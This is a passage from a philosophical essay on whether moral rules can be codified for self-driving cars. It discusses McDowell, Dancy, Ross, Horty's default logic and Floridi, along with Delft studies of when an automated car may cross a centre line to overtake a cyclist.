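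The Wittgenstein example removes a reason for expecting a moral code to exist, but it doesn't show that none does. It works equally well for adding 2, and McDowell accepts that a formula covers that series. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise, which McDowell says should seem obvious "to an unprejudiced eye". The long record of codes that needed exceptions is some evidence for that premise, but it isn't proof.

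Even if McDowell is right, his argument is about principles that someone can state in words, and a car's specification may also be a trained network. He describes moral learning as a process in which a pupil sees a few examples, hears some talk about them and then copes with new cases, which sounds closer to training than to programming. A wise person's brain is also finite, so something finite can judge well. An adequate finite specification could therefore still exist even if nobody can write the rules down, though engineers may never manage to build one.

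### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy's moral particularism is more radical. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he argues that moral thought does not depend on principles at all. He thinks moral reasons vary with context, as reasons for belief do. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe it is blue. Similarly, wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but it can count in favour if the point is to protest against the law.

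1. A feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all.
2. A moral principle makes a feature count the same way everywhere.
3. So moral judgement cannot depend on principles, and people who rely on them will sometimes go wrong.

If an adult is crossing on red, that may be a reason for the car to hit the adult rather than someone else, since the adult could have waited. When a four-year-old does this, it suggests that the child does not understand traffic, which is a reason to protect the child more.

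The first premise is plausible, but it does not show that rules fail. The earlier penalties for hitting a pedestrian need only a larger interaction term. If $r$ is 1 for someone crossing on red, $k$ is 1 for a small child, and both are otherwise 0, the penalty could be

$$10-3r+4k+5rk.$$

Crossing on red lowers the penalty for an adult from 10 to 7 but raises it for a child from 14 to 16. The same feature has opposite effects in the two cases, yet the whole rule fits on one line. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever discuss this kind of reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), using the example of Kant, who arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when the moral law permits the act. Happiness is then a reason in some cases and not in others, but the theory is still fully principled.

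Dancy's examples show that rules must include more features and specify how those features combine. To show that rules fail, a particularist must also claim that no finite formula could describe how reasons combine. Selim Berker calls this claim noncombinatorialism and argues that it undermines the particularist's own position, because if no one could state how reasons combine into a verdict, it is hard to explain what "counts in favour" means.

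Suppose someone says that a promise is a reason to act, then adds "unless the act is immoral", then "unless somebody extracted the promise by force". Dancy says the result is no longer a reason, because the absence of force doesn't count in favour of keeping the promise. It only lets the promise count. The longer statement only guarantees that it contains a reason. That may be a good point about moral explanation, but a guarantee is enough for an engineer, since the car has to choose the right manoeuvre whether or not the formula separates the reasons from the conditions under which they count.

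His other complaint, that adding features "has no obvious stopping point", is more worrying for engineers. Ridge and McKeever (2006), in *Principled Ethics*, defend "generalism as a regulative ideal", roughly the view that people should keep trying to codify morality. One of their arguments is that some people judge well in new situations, which would hardly be possible unless there were finitely many kinds of reason, with finitely many exceptions that work in regular ways. Critics reply that this assumes too much about wise people, who may also fail when circumstances are completely new. But if they do, a rule that fails in such cases may be no worse than the best human judges.

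### Duties that hold other things equal

The philosopher W. D. Ross dealt with exceptions differently. In 1930 he listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises, acting justly and not harming people. Each duty always counts, but another may outweigh it. Ross called them prima facie duties, and philosophers often say they hold "other things equal". On this view, an exception does not refute a principle. Someone who breaks a promise to save a life is right to do so, even though the duty to keep promises still applies.

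Ross gave no formula for settling conflicts between duties and left them to judgement. At the crossing, the duties not to harm the pedestrian ahead, the pedestrian on the right and the passenger all apply, but they don't determine which manoeuvre the car should make. Ross can therefore keep his principles only by accepting that they don't decide every case. A planner's formula uses weights where Ross relied on judgement, and McDowell would doubt that weights can replace it. Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* discusses a similar difficulty in medical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress revived Ross's approach. Many people in that field now respond by "specifying" the general principles, which means spelling them out for particular kinds of case.

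### A policy instead of a theory

A self-driving car needs only a policy for choosing manoeuvres, not a complete moral theory that explains why every right act is right. Ridge and McKeever illustrate the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" defines success but is nearly useless as advice. An investor does better with "have a diversified portfolio", which will sometimes be wrong but can still be the best advice available.

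Particularists recommend dropping the rules and examining each case more closely. Nobody can do that when a car has a second and a half to act. A manufacturer could do it in advance, but its engineers may interpret the facts in their customers' favour. Ridge and McKeever note that principles can help against such self-serving reasoning, because people adopt them before their own interests are at stake. They also cite research in other fields in which rules mostly outperformed expert judgement. That research is weak support here, because much of it concerns predictions that people can later check, unlike moral verdicts.

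A car without moral rules would still follow a specification rather than exercise judgement, even if that specification were only "brake in lane". An argument against every finite specification therefore gives designers no reason to prefer one over another, but it does give them a reason to expect mistakes and look for them.

"Good enough" still needs a standard, and a high average is not sufficient because it can hide errors like the hybrid model's preference for a cat over a man. If McDowell is right, no rule will be acceptable in every case, but a designer can still try to make mistakes rare and prevent grotesque ones.

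### Defaults and exceptions

A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger reason defeats it. John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) describes such rules with default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. A default has the form "if $X$, then normally $Y$" and is triggered when $X$ is true. It is defeated when a triggered default of higher priority supports a conclusion incompatible with $Y$. In default logic, unlike ordinary logic, a new fact can remove a conclusion that already followed.

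Take a car whose brakes have failed, with one default and two exceptions:

- $D$: if the brakes have failed, stay in lane.
- $E_1$: if there is a person ahead and nobody in the next lane, change lanes.
- $E_2$: if there is a person ahead and a soft barrier within reach, steer into the barrier.

The designer ranks them $D<E_2<E_1$, because moving into an empty lane hurts nobody and hitting the barrier may break the passenger's wrist. In every row of the table, a person is ahead of the car.

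| Other facts | Triggered | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the next lane, concrete island | $D$ | Stay in lane |
| Next lane empty, concrete island | $D$, $E_1$ | Change lanes |
| Person in the next lane, soft barrier | $D$, $E_2$ | Hit the barrier |
| Next lane empty, soft barrier | $D$, $E_1$, $E_2$ | Change lanes |
| Nobody in the next lane, which has an open trench; concrete island | $D$, $E_1$ | Change lanes, into the trench |

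Brake failure always triggers $D$, so the car has a rule to follow even in cases nobody thought of. But the designer also has to rank the exceptions, because without a ranking between $E_1$ and $E_2$ the logic would allow either manoeuvre in the fourth row.

The last row is the unforeseen case. No rule covers trenches, so the car treats the trench as an empty lane. A designer who learns of this might add $E_3$, "if there is a trench in the next lane, do not change lanes", and give it the highest priority. $E_3$ would defeat $E_1$, but on Horty's basic definition a defeated default can still defeat weaker ones, so $E_1$ would still defeat $D$. The rules would then forbid changing lanes but select no manoeuvre.

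A safer repair is to exclude $E_1$ when there is a trench, which removes $E_1$ from consideration. $D$ then applies again and the car stays in its lane. Horty added exclusion to the logic for cases like Dancy's example of a drug that cancels the usual link between looking red and being red. He uses exclusion to argue that general principles are compatible with reasons that vary from case to case.

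Richard Holton, whose work Ridge and McKeever describe, suggests that moral principles contain a hidden "that's it" clause. For example, an act is wrong if it is a lie and "that's it", meaning no other principle overrides this one, given the facts. A person can at least try to judge whether anything else matters, but the car can only check whether the exceptions on its list apply, and it drives into the trench because the list was too short. The list also needs yes-or-no facts, so if the planner is 95% confident that the next lane is empty, somebody has to decide whether that is enough to trigger $E_1$.

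### Are infinitely many hazards a problem?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi told Trusted Reviews that an ethics algorithm for cars is "impossible" because a car could face infinitely many hazards (*Getting driverless cars to make ethical decisions is 'impossible', says Oxford professor*). A designer could tell the car to stop whenever there is a cat in the road, he said, unless a big truck is close behind at 70 mph and the owner's children are in the car, in which case it should kill the cat. He thought one could keep adding "only if" and "unless" forever.

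A finite program can handle infinitely many cases, as in long multiplication, unless the cases need separate instructions, and his own example suggests that hazards don't. Suppose the penalty is 1 for hitting the cat and 1,000 for a collision with the truck. The car should stop only if stopping adds less than 1 in 1,000 to the chance that the truck will hit it. This comparison covers trucks at every speed and distance without another "unless", and if the penalty for a collision depends on how many people are in the car, it also covers any number of children.

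To repair the argument, Floridi would need to show that hazards differ morally in infinitely many ways that no finite set of features and weights can handle acceptably. McDowell and the strongest particularists believe something close to this, and Floridi would need arguments like theirs to support it, because the number of hazards does not. The rules could fail even if there were few hazards, since a single accident with no defensible answer would be enough.

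Floridi made a better argument when he contrasted driving with closed situations in which the programmer controls everything. On an open road, a car will sooner or later meet something that its features do not describe, as it did with the trench. That is a good reason to expect some bad answers, but not to think that an algorithm is impossible. Floridi found it hard to imagine a driverless car succeeding on open roads unless he could take the wheel. Waymo's cars now drive on such roads with nobody at the wheel, though only in areas the company chose, not on long trips like Oxford to Rome.

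### Crossing the line to pass a cyclist

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied exceptions in ordinary traffic in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025). They interviewed 18 experts on self-driving cars, 12 from universities and six from industry. The experts watched a video of a car behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. A double yellow line prohibited overtaking, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger was on the way to an important meeting.

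The researchers sorted the experts' reasons into 13 categories, including safety, legality, comfort and efficiency. Only one expert, a specialist in the law on self-driving cars, said outright that the car should stay behind the cyclist, while several said it should overtake. Two of those who favoured overtaking had earlier treated obeying traffic law as a moral baseline, so they seem to have regarded the law as a default with exceptions. But the interviewers had asked what would happen next, not what should happen, so the study is a poor guide to how many experts would approve of overtaking.

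Some experts cited safety as a reason to follow and others as a reason to overtake, because they had different dangers in mind. Overtaking can cause a collision, and a slow car can disrupt the traffic behind it. These are two separate reasons rather than one of Dancy's reasons that change sides. A planner could estimate both risks and add them up.

Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety should always come first, that obeying the law should be the default, and that a car may depart from the law for comfort or efficiency if safety is "fully maintained". Taken literally, that condition would almost never allow the car to overtake, since moving into the opposite lane nearly always adds some risk. Somebody still has to decide how much added risk is acceptable.

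*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes software the same group built to monitor a planner for such cases. The software continually scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 on behalf of a policymaker, a cyclist and the driver. The policymaker's score falls when the car crosses the centre line. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes too close or follows closely for too long. The driver's score starts to fall after the car has been close behind the cyclist for ten seconds, and then halves about every three and a half seconds. If any score drops below 0.7, the planner looks for a new path and may temporarily lower its penalty for breaking traffic rules.

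In a simulation with one car and one cyclist, the ordinary planner stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the monitor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car then crossed the line, overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger does not resolve conflicts between people's reasons. But the scoring formulas settle part of the conflict in advance. A car one metre over the line still gets 0.82 for obeying the law, while a policymaker who regards the line as absolute would give it 0.

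A companion paper, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), directly compares three ways of overtaking and one of staying behind, using a weighted sum of the three people's scores. With equal weights, the path that passed closest to the cyclist scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could change which path scored highest.

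The close pass probably did well partly because the method averages each score over the whole path, so a short dangerous moment has little effect. With the distance settings from the first simulation, spending one second a metre from the cyclist would lower the cyclist's average score over 20 seconds by only about 0.04.

The researchers also multiply each total by a "balance" factor, which falls as the weights become more unequal and is meant to stop designers from neglecting anyone. But the factor depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same number and cannot change which path wins. If anyone's weight is zero, all four paths tie at zero.

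These methods suit a car that has time to reconsider and a better path available. At the crossing, the car would hit somebody or something long before the driver's ten seconds of patience were over. If the designer replaced the scores with injury scores, every path might fall below somebody's threshold, and the monitor would keep triggering a search for an acceptable path when none exists.
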